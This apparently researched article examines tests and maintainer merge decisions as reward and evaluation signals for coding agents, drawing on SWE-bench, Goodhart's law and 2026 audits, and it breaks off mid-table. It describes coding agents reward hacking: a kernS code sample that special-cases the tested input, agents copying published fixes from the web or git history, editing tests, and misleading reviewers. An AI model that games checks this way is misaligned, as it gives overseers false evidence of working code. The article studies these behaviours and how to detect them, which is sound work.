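# Passing tests and maintainer acceptance as signals for training and evaluating coding agents

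## How tests and code review each judge a code change

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository (a software project's stored files and their history) over many steps with little human help. Companies that build these agents need to tell good code changes from bad ones to evaluate and train them. Most rely on automatic tests, short programs that run the changed code and check its behavior. Tests are fast and inexpensive to run, but agents have learned to pass them without solving the task.

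Besides running tests, software projects have long relied on code review, in which other people read a proposed change and someone with authority over the project accepts or rejects it. Some researchers and companies now treat that decision as a better measure of useful code than a test result. Whether it is harder to game, or just another imperfect proxy for good software, depends partly on what tests and review each cover. The history of one small bug illustrates much of this.

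### One bug fix, from report to merge

Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks each new username against a pattern meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that "alice" followed by a line break also passed the check, because the pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. Grosse proposed replacing the start and end markers `^` and `$` with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`, but did not know how to submit the change.

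Programmers call such a report an issue. Django's *Triaging tickets*, a guide for contributors, divides the work that follows among triagers, bug fixers, reviewers and mergers. Triagers check that the issue is real. Anyone may triage, fix or review, but the project's Steering Council must vote to appoint a merger, who can then add code to the project. Most projects have people with this authority, usually called maintainers.

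A triager accepted Grosse's report, and a contributor, Ryan Schave, took it on. The fix came as a pull request (PR), a proposed change that others can inspect before anyone adds it to the repository.

Opening a pull request usually starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic tests and checks that a project runs on every proposed change. A server builds the code with the change included, runs the project's tests, and often checks formatting and security. GitHub, the website that hosts Django's code, displays the results in the pull request. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, a change that passes everything is ready for a team member to review or merge. This step is automatic and follows decisions people made earlier, when they wrote the tests and chose which ones to run.

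According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, reviewers can comment, approve or request changes. Django's guide asks them to confirm that a bug fix comes with a test, and that the test fails when they remove the fix. They should also try to break the change, and finally ask themselves whether they are happy with it. The guide calls this last question "fairly subjective". It includes whether the approach makes sense, the scope is appropriate, the names are good and older code will still work.

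In the username case, a reviewer named Tim pointed out that the new tests did not cover a line break at the start of a username. The ticket went back to the author, marked as needing improvement. The author found that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this part of Django, so the old pattern already rejected a leading line break. The revised change kept `^` and replaced only the end marker. A CI run could not have revealed the missing test, because it only runs tests that someone has already written.

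The project then merged the change and closed the ticket as fixed. The corrected pattern is still in the source code that Django publishes.

Merge requirements vary widely between projects. *Contributing*, the guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, requires passing CI and approval by two core developers, and under the project's governance rules, one core contributor's objection can hold up a code change. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, projects on GitHub have to switch on requirements for passing CI and approval, and administrators can bypass them by default. A merge may therefore mean that two developers carefully reviewed the change or that one administrator merged it without review, and the merge record alone does not show which.

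### From merged change to scored task

The username fix later became an exercise for AI models. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then processed each candidate as follows:

1. Separate the tests in the pull request from the rest of the change. The rest is the golden patch, the human-written fix that serves as the reference solution.
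2. Restore the repository to its state before the merge.
3. Add the new tests and run them. At least one must fail, since the bug is back.
4. Apply the golden patch and run them again. A test that failed before must now pass.

This left 2,294 tasks. In each one, the agent receives the text of the issue and the restored repository, but not the tests that will score its work, which are called hidden tests. When the agent has finished, the grading program applies its patch and runs two groups of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests check that the bug is gone, and "pass-to-pass" tests check that nothing else has broken. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved. About 60% of the tasks have just one fail-to-pass test, so whether the bug counts as fixed often depends on a single test. The median number of pass-to-pass tests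 is 51.

Many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three people reviewing each task. The screening removed 68.3%, mostly because the issue left out something essential or because the tests could fail a valid solution. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding agents.

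The username bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its golden patch, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines. Grosse's proposal is written differently but behaves the same way, so it should also pass tests that check behavior.

Other researchers have widely reused this method. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors that cover other programming languages, visual bugs and longer tasks. Another survey, *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), notes that recent datasets use projects' own CI configurations to rebuild the environment the code needs to run.

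Developers build training tasks the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models split merged pull requests into a fix and its tests, restore the earlier repository, and use the pass or fail result of one script as a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and the training program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps taken in high-scoring attempts more likely. With this kind of reward, the adjustment reflects nothing about the code except whether it passed the tests.

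Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a change that a maintainer approved and merged. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) counts this as a strength of the benchmark, since it means maintainers have vetted every sample. Their approval is a good reason to trust the golden patch, but a weaker reason to trust the tests as a judge of other patches, because the maintainers accepted those tests alongside one particular fix that they had also read. The approvals are also old, with half of the tasks dating from 2020 or earlier.

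A test-based task relies on maintainers' past decision to merge the original change, and no maintainer reviews the agent's patch. The patch can pass with confusing names, unrelated edits or a needless new dependency, all of which are listed in scikit-learn's guidelines as things for contributors to avoid or reviewers to look for. It can also pass without adding any tests, because the grader runs the tests from the original change, whereas Django requires contributions to include tests. Researchers have since shown test-passing patches to maintainers to see how far their judgments differ from the test results.

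### Wrong passes and wrong failures

A test result is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The Qwen Team considers every verifier a proxy for human intent, whether it is a set of tests, a written list of criteria or another AI model. A merge decision is also a proxy, though perhaps a closer one. Maintainers can merge code that later breaks, or reject good code because nobody has time to maintain it.

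Any grader can make the mistake of accepting a bad change (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative).

OpenAI's 2024 announcement gives a clear example of how tests can produce false negatives. A scikit-learn user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the setting will be removed, in the exact wording the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent sees the issue but not that discussion. If it just makes the setting work, which is a natural reading of the complaint, it fails the test.

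Another task in the same announcement shows how a false positive could arise. In SymPy, a library for algebra, the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The test line that came with the fix checks exactly that input:

```python
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

A patch could satisfy it like this (simplified):

```python
def kernS(s):
    if s == "(2*x)/(x-1)":
        x = Symbol("x")
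        return 2*x/(x-1)
    ...  # the faulty code, unchanged
```

The function passes the test but still crashes on other expressions of the same form. Hiding the test from the agent does little to prevent this, because the issue text quotes the input the test uses, and an agent can guess what the test will check. A reviewer would see the problem in the first line of the function.

OpenAI's annotators gave this task the best possible mark, reasoning that the test would cover all possible solutions. Their instructions help explain the mark, because they asked annotators to rate whether the tests would reject valid solutions and mentioned tests that were easy to game only as an example of what they might enter in a free-text field. The screening that produced SWE-bench Verified therefore targeted false negatives much more than false positives. Brand and Denain do warn that a patch can pass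 the tests and still introduce bugs, so reported scores may be too high.

If an agent wrote the special case above to pass the tests, that would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. The Qwen Team classes reward hacking as a type of false positive. An ordinary false positive can come from an honest attempt that misses a case the tests also miss, whereas a reward-hacking agent exploits a weakness in the test-based check. Agents have also looked up the original fix or altered the tests, and audits have since recorded how often this happens.

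### Measuring a model and training one

Developers use signals such as test results both to evaluate finished models and to train models. These signals change the model only during training.

An evaluation can be useful despite some errors. For example, a flawed test that fails every model lowers all their scores but leaves their ranking unchanged. Other problems can make an evaluation unreliable, such as models having seen the answers. OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of the username task, could write out the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing such leaks and flawed tests.

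False positives do more harm in training than in evaluation. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times, solves it properly once, and twice passes by special-casing the tested input. In an evaluation, the tests give a pass rate of 3% instead of the true 1%, an error of two percentage points. If the same tests are used as a reward in training, two of the three rewarded attempts are wrong. The next round of attempts will probably contain more special cases, which will also be rewarded. False negatives are harmful too, because they teach the model to avoid correct solutions.

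This results from optimization pressure, which is how strongly a model is trained or selected to score well on a given signal. Evaluation also involves some of this pressure. A company that builds several versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a benchmark is selecting for that benchmark's mistakes, though far more weakly than a training run that rewards them directly.

Training and evaluation also differ in how much human review they would need. The Qwen Team considers review by human experts faithful to what people want and resistant to gaming, but unable to scale. A group of maintainers could supply the few hundred verdicts a benchmark needs, but reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt at every task. The scikit-learn project asks two core developers to approve even a single change.

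## Theory: what makes a signal hard to game

A model trained on merge decisions would learn to get patches merged, just as a model trained on tests learns to pass tests. How much good software this produces depends on how well the signal still tracks software quality once a model is optimizing for it. Most of the theory on this comes from economics and reinforcement learning research, and it applies to any measure used as a target.

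### True quality, the human rating and the training score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly.) The oracle reward is what the developers truly want, such as a correct program. The human reward is the rating a person gives, usually alone and with limited time. The training reward is an automatic score used in place of the human rating, because asking a person to rate every output would cost too much.

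For a coding agent, the oracle reward would be whether a change improves the software over its lifetime, which nobody can observe when the change is merged. The maintainer's merge decision is a human reward. The training reward is usually a test result, though it could also be the output of a model that predicts merge decisions.

Reviewers can reject a patch that exploits the gap between the training score and human judgment, but they will not notice one that exploits the gap between human judgment and true quality. Wen and colleagues argue that the human rating is harder to exploit than the training score, partly because the model receives the score but never the rating, so a trick that raises the score raises the rating only if it also works on people. That protection disappears if developers use merge decisions as the reward. It was also incomplete in their own experiments, where training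 raised human approval of programs without making the programs more correct.

The programming task used by Wen and colleagues shows that human judgment can be close to a weak test. In a pilot study, evaluators judged programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This score correlated with the human ratings at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two human raters (0.63). Actual correctness, measured by passing the full set of about 34 tests, had a lower correlation (0.49). The evaluators were engineering and computer science students with ten minutes per program, so maintainers who know their own project may do better.

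### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* credits Marilyn Strathern with the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

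The regressional variant needs only random error. If a score equals true quality plus noise, picking the highest scores also favors noise that raised them, so the selected items turn out worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, selecting strongly on a signal leads to cases where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Few human contributors would submit a function that special-cases the one input in the bug report, so when one of their patches passes the test, that is decent evidence that the contributor understood the bug. An agent that makes thousands of attempts will produce kinds of patches that nobody had seen when developers came to trust tests.

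Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Pull request descriptions could become unreliable in the same way, because careful programmers tend to write both good code and thorough descriptions, but a language model can write a thorough description for any patch.

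The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. The best-known example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In software, an example would be an agent that alters the tests or misdescribes its patch to reviewers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its models too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

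*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. A few patches that pass review and later corrupt users' data may therefore matter more than many small misjudgments of style. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that true performance often falls once optimization of a proxy passes a critical point, and proposes a rule for stopping training earlier.

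### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy reward can be hacked. A policy is a way of behaving, such as how one trained version of an agent behaves. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank at least one pair of those policies in opposite orders. An agent could then gain proxy reward and lose true reward by switching from one policy to the other.

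Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though that is a worse job. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it never ranks a worse job above a better one. Roughly, a proxy can omit things as long as together they don't outweigh any single thing it includes. Tests seem to omit too much by this standard, since they leave out readability, scope and ease of maintenance.

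Their main theorem is stricter. If a policy may choose at random among actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same score. An invented example shows why randomness matters. Suppose a careful fix is worth 1, a special-cased fix 0.2 and no fix 0, while the tests award 1, 1 and 0. If each agent always does the same thing, the tests never reverse the true order, although they score the careful and special-cased fixes equally. But an agent that writes a careful fix half the time and nothing otherwise averages 0.5 in true value and 0.5 from the tests. An agent that always special-cases gets 0.2 in true value and 1 from the tests, so training on the tests favors the worse agent.

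Reviewers can also rank agents wrongly. Suppose they accept every careful fix and 30% of the special cases. An agent that writes a careful fix 25% of the time is better than one that always special-cases (0.25 against 0.2), but gets fewer patches accepted (25% against 30%). In this example, however, reviewers wrongly prefer the special-casing agent only when the other agent's rate of careful fixes is between 20% and 30%. With tests, the range is 20% to 100%. Both signals are hackable under the definition, but reviewers are much harder to hack.

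Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, since an agent may never find the policies that exploit it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should set a threshold for true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting rule that a proxy correlated with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has lower true reward than a reference policy, such as the model before training. By this standard, an agent that goes from 25% careful fixes to only special cases has hacked its reward, but one that goes from 10% careful fixes to only special cases has not, because its average true value rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

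A reward model with a low error rate on past data can still produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low error guarantees a good result, but that at any fixed level of error there are realistic data sets for which the trained policy can perform badly. The main cause is that training shifts the policy toward outputs that were rare in the data. If a developer trained a model on past merge decisions about human pull requests and used its predictions as the reward, this problem would arise once agents' patches stopped resembling those pull requests.

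### A worked comparison

In this invented example, an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 400 are good. Tests pass 95% of the good patches and 30% of the bad ones. Reviewers accept 68% of the good patches and 10% of the bad ones. In the last row, the agent has trained on the reviewers' verdicts and learned to make bad patches look acceptable, so reviewers accept 40% of them.

| Gate | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Good share of accepted patches | Youden's J |
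|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 380 | 180 | 68% | 0.65 |
| Reviewers | 272 | 60 | 82% | 0.58 |
| Tests, then reviewers | 258 | 18 | 93% | 0.62 |
| Reviewers, after training | 272 | 240 | 53% | 0.28 |

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes noisy rewards in coding tasks using Youden's J, the share of good answers a grader accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. A grader that decides at random has a J of 0. Common training methods compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task, so learning depends on the gap between the average rewards of good and bad attempts. With pass-or-fail rewards, that gap is J.

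Before training, reviewers look like the better choice for keeping only good patches, though using them loses 128 good ones. Tests have the higher J, which suggests faster progress in reinforcement learning if errors are purely random. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that false positives do more damage than false negatives at the same J, which favors the reviewers.

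The 93% figure for both gates in sequence assumes that their errors are independent. If all 60 bad patches that reviewers would accept are among the 180 that pass the tests, all 60 get through both gates instead of 18. Good patches then make up about 81% of those accepted, slightly less than with reviewers alone.

After training, reviewers accept 512 patches instead of 332. A company that tracked only its agent's merge rate would see it climb from 33% to 51%, although the agent still writes 400 good patches. The 82% measured before training did not measure how easily the agent could find bad patches that reviewers accept, so a signal that is accurate before optimization may not stay accurate under it.

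A rise from 10% to 40% is plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that worked without a reference answer and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. Its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%, although the stronger model had not been trained against it.

Selecting solutions by whether they pass tests can exploit errors in the tests, even without any training. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) analyzes systems that keep generating solutions until one passes. False positives cap the accuracy of this method, however much computing power it uses. With the invented numbers, the first patch to pass is good 68% of the time, whether the agent is allowed ten attempts or ten thousand.

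### Random errors and errors an agent can learn

Some experiments suggest that noisy rewards do little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short Python problems while randomly reversing test results. In their main experiment, each reversal applied to all attempts at a problem in that round. The final score stayed within one percentage point of normal training when results were reversed 20% of the time, and within about two points at 30%, though the margins of error allow larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The program drew new reversals each time a problem came up, so the model had no persistent error to exploit.

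In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal sums, using an otherwise exact grader to which they had deliberately added errors. When the grader also rewarded any answer containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, kept its arithmetic mostly correct and stopped improving too early. When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text and invent the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an exact grader. The initial rate of false positives did not predict the outcome, and training could still collapse when that rate was very low.

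False negatives did less damage. When the grader rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model learned to avoid that format and then caught up. Similarly, a maintainer who consistently rejects working patches over naming or layout may slow an agent down while teaching it the project's conventions. But if a maintainer consistently trusts a certain kind of explanation, the agent can exploit that trust.

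Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency, because a model can learn to trigger some errors and not others. Their evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Does expert review pass the test?

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* judges signals by three qualities. Scalability is whether developers can produce the signal cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether its judgments stay reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and against a model that keeps improving. The paper rates unit tests as scalable and relatively robust but narrow, and LLM graders (language models that judge another model's work) as scalable and faithful but open to exploitation. It rates expert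 human review as falling short only on scalability.

The paper asserts that last rating without testing it. Its experiments use tests, LLM graders, user feedback and an AI evaluator, but none trains a model against expert reviewers.

Its experiment with user feedback weakens the claim about scale. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers using a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labeled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative toward the assistant's previous step. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Expert judgment can evidently reach training scale when people produce it during their ordinary work, as maintainers do when they merge or close a pull request. But the labels are less faithful than the engineers' own judgments, because they are a model's reading of what the engineers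 meant. The records also cover only past behavior, not the new attempts a model makes in training.

How faithful a review is depends on the conditions under which it is done. Wen and colleagues treat the combined judgment of several experts without time limits as close to the oracle reward, and one hurried person's rating as a weaker signal. A maintainer may decide whether to merge under either set of conditions.

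Robustness has the least support. Maintainers have long dealt with contributors who want their patches merged, but a contributor learns from a handful of verdicts, whereas a training run could learn from many thousands. Review may look robust partly because it has been too expensive for anyone to optimize hard against it. If so, making human verdicts cheaper, or training a model to imitate them, would remove some of that protection.

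### How many verdicts it takes

Even without gaming, merge decisions are an expensive way to compare agents. Suppose maintainers merge 50% of one agent's patches and 55% of another's. A standard calculation gives the number of patches per agent needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none:

```
(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560
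```

A common correction for small samples raises this to roughly 1,600 patches per agent. If each review takes half an hour, comparing the two agents takes 1,600 hours, or forty working weeks for one person. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce the number of patches needed. Having a few maintainers judge many patches each could increase it, since each maintainer's verdicts would reflect the same personal habits.

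Errors in the verdicts increase the number of patches needed to compare two agents. If 50% of one agent's patches are good and 55% of the other's are, the invented reviewers would accept 39% and 41.9% of their patches, respectively. Detecting that 2.9-point gap takes about 4,500 patches per agent. The invented tests would need about 3,400 patches per agent, but a computer can run the tests overnight. A later experiment found that real maintainers also disagree with one another.

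Training needs far more verdicts. Egashira and colleagues' small experiment generated 256 answers at every training step, which would take 128 hours to review at half an hour each. A mixed scheme, with tests on most steps and people on some, would need less review time. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used an exact grader every ten steps, learning was delayed but no longer stuck at a plateau. Preventing collapse required the exact grader every second step, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded word.

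### Properties that should matter

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists cost, availability, speed of feedback and resistance to corruption among the qualities to weigh in a metric. To limit gaming, he discusses keeping metrics secret, randomizing them, combining several, and choosing them after the fact. For tests and merge decisions, these properties seem most relevant:

- *Hidden criteria.* An agent cannot aim directly at a test it has not seen, unless the issue text gives the test away. During training, though, every reward reveals something about the criteria, so secrecy wears off with use. Maintainers publish some of their criteria in contributor guides and leave others unwritten. Manheim notes that secrecy conflicts with fairness and transparency, which human contributors also need.
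- *Adaptation.* A fixed set of tests accepts the same trick every time. A reviewer who has caught a trick can look for it again, and can object to something that no guideline mentions. Automatic graders can adapt too: the Qwen Team regularly had an AI reviewer search recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the list that its monitor penalizes. In both cases, someone or something has to notice the trick first.
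- *Independent errors.* Review adds most when it catches what tests miss. A maintainer who sees that CI has passed and merges without reading adds nothing. More graders do not necessarily help either, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLM graders were worth only about two independent votes.
- *Delay.* Tests can return a result in minutes, while a pull request may wait for days. By then a model in training has changed, and the verdict describes an older version. A late verdict can be better informed, however, if problems have had time to surface.
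- *Cost per verdict.* Expensive verdicts limit both the precision of an evaluation and the amount of training. They also limit how much practice an agent gets at fooling the grader.
- *Influence over the grader.* An agent with access to the test files may change them, but a grading program can restore the originals before it runs. Reviewers are open to influence through the pull request itself, where the agent may write the description, choose which tests to add and answer objections. Taking those channels away would also deprive reviewers of information they use to judge honest patches.

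## Audits of test-based scores and rewards

Audits from 2026 measured how often tests wrongly accept or reject patches written in good faith, and how often agents game the tests. The audits suggest that developers can repair many faulty tests but have to keep searching for new forms of gaming.

### Tests that misjudge honest patches

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. The tests required details of one specific implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for behavior missing from the task description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

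One faulty task is to make a diagram tool in Pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't include that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function crashes the tests before they check anything. Another task comes from a SymPy pull request that fixed three bugs in one function, and its tests cover all three even though its description covers only one.

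Faults of this kind produce false negatives, and the audit found so many partly because OpenAI picked tasks that a model kept failing. The 59.4% is therefore not an estimate for the whole benchmark, of which the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16%. The audit also provides little evidence about false positives, because models usually pass tasks with weak tests.

Overly strict tests can reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require Django's `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that supplies a detail nobody could deduce from the task has probably seen the answer.

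OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its 731 public tasks generally require longer changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in these tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

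This audit found strict tests, incomplete \
descriptions, misleading descriptions, and weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers picked weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. The agent-assisted review therefore found fewer causes of false positives, which are more harmful in training than false negatives. OpenAI attributes many of the faults to tests that contributors wrote to check one specific change.

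Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, a larger share than OpenAI's estimate because they counted small repairs. In 223 tasks, for example, they changed only the files that control how the tests run. They attributed 34 cases to weak tests. In one case, from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the tests check only how a new cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

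In another task, the tests expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the task description omitted this requirement. No agent setup had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added it. Afterward, all five systems in their comparison did. The best system solves 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark, so many earlier failures were probably caused by flaws in the tasks.

Faulty tasks also waste training time. *The Verification Horizon* describes an AI judge that inspects training tasks in advance. It explores the repository and assesses whether the description is clear and whether the tests match it. Some descriptions pointed to private Slack discussions, and some tests expected a typing error in the output. Compared with human labels, a version that could see the reference fix scored 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for the match between tests and description. (The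 score, F1, combines missed cases and false alarms.)

Tasks that the model never solved were far more often low-quality than tasks it usually solved, so a task that looks hard may just be broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, but results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

### How often agents look for the answer

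Agents game tests in three main ways:

- *Recovering the published fix.* The fix may be on the web, in a newer release of the software, or in later commits that the task's builders failed to remove from the repository.
- *Altering the tests or the grader.* An agent may edit test files, tamper with the program that runs them, or fake something the tests depend on.
- *Fitting the visible tests.* An agent may special-case the inputs it can see, as in the `kernS` example.

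Recovering the fix is the best-documented of these. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web in 57% of attempts and in the repository's history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Jain sealed the history and restricted web access, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and has its own model, Composer 2.5. Composer 2.5's score fell the most in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

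These figures also suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. It passed about 55% of all tasks by retrieving the fix, but its score fell only 14 points when it could no longer do so. Dan and colleagues similarly found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and that it still passed 237 of them with GitHub blocked. Retrieval therefore inflates a score by less than its frequency suggests. In training, however, every successful copy earns a reward, even on tasks the model could have solved by itself.

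In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models three times on each task in two benchmarks. A majority vote of three AI judges determined whether an agent had sought a shortcut. With web access and ordinary instructions, agents sought shortcuts in 61% to 90% of attempts at SWE-bench Multilingual and passed with a shortcut's help in up to 72% of attempts. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, they sought shortcuts almost as often (56% to 89%) but passed with a shortcut's help in only 3% to 8% of attempts, probably because there was less to find.

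Cutting off the network barely changed how often the agents tried to look up existing solutions. Adding an instruction to work out the solution independently reduced attempts to between 9% and 14% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and to 10% or less on DeepSWE. One model's pass rate on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 89.6% to 76.9%, the same as its score with the network cut off but no instruction. Ludwig and colleagues used the three models they were testing as judges, though the judges agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of the attempts in a sample from one model.

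*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested eight models on 20 hard tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. The agents could read files but not change them, had no network access, and worked in repositories without later commits. Because the environment contained no answers, the study counts attempts to find them, not successes. At least one model made such an attempt on 18 of the 20 tasks. The two exceptions were simple jobs, one of which was to correct an email address in a copyright notice. Agents typically started by working on the task itself, searched the repository's history when they got stuck, and then moved on to Git's internal storage and the rest of the disk.

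Some of what Gui counted may be ordinary work. His most severe category includes listing the system's installed libraries and header files, which a programmer working on Linux might do for good reasons. Gui accepts that it was legitimate in one task, which involved a build failure. He treats recalling a fix from training as honest, whereas Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut once the agent acts on it, so their rates are not directly comparable.

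The two studies that tested Claude Opus 4.8 disagree sharply. Gui ran it as a baseline, found only package queries in the build task, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Jain found that the same model retrieved the fix in most of its successful attempts. Jain used the model's highest effort setting and allowed web access, and noted that agents hacked more when told to keep working without stopping. Hacking rates therefore seem to depend on the environment and instructions as well as the model.

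### The Qwen team's measurements

*The Verification Horizon* reports on gaming in an environment that its developers had already hardened. They had removed commits made after the original pull request and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then classified the behavior of the model Qwen-Turbo on its training tasks. 60.0% of the model's attempts passed.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
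|---|---|---|
| Fitting visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test-running setup | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving solution artifacts, such as the original patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Altering tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Five of the seven behaviors were associated with lower pass rates. The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that hardening had made them less useful for passing. But agents may also turn to these tricks when they are stuck, in which case the low pass rates partly reflect hard tasks. Retrieving solution artifacts was rare but was associated with a pass rate 12 points above the average. All the correlations with passing were weak. The strongest was −0.11, and the one for retrieving solution artifacts was 0.05.

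Because hardening had not stopped agents from looking for answers, the team added a monitor during training. It records an agent's commands, network requests and file edits and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and any match lowers the reward. The results below are averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and the last row is the sum of the two kinds of passes.

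| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hacks, passing or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |
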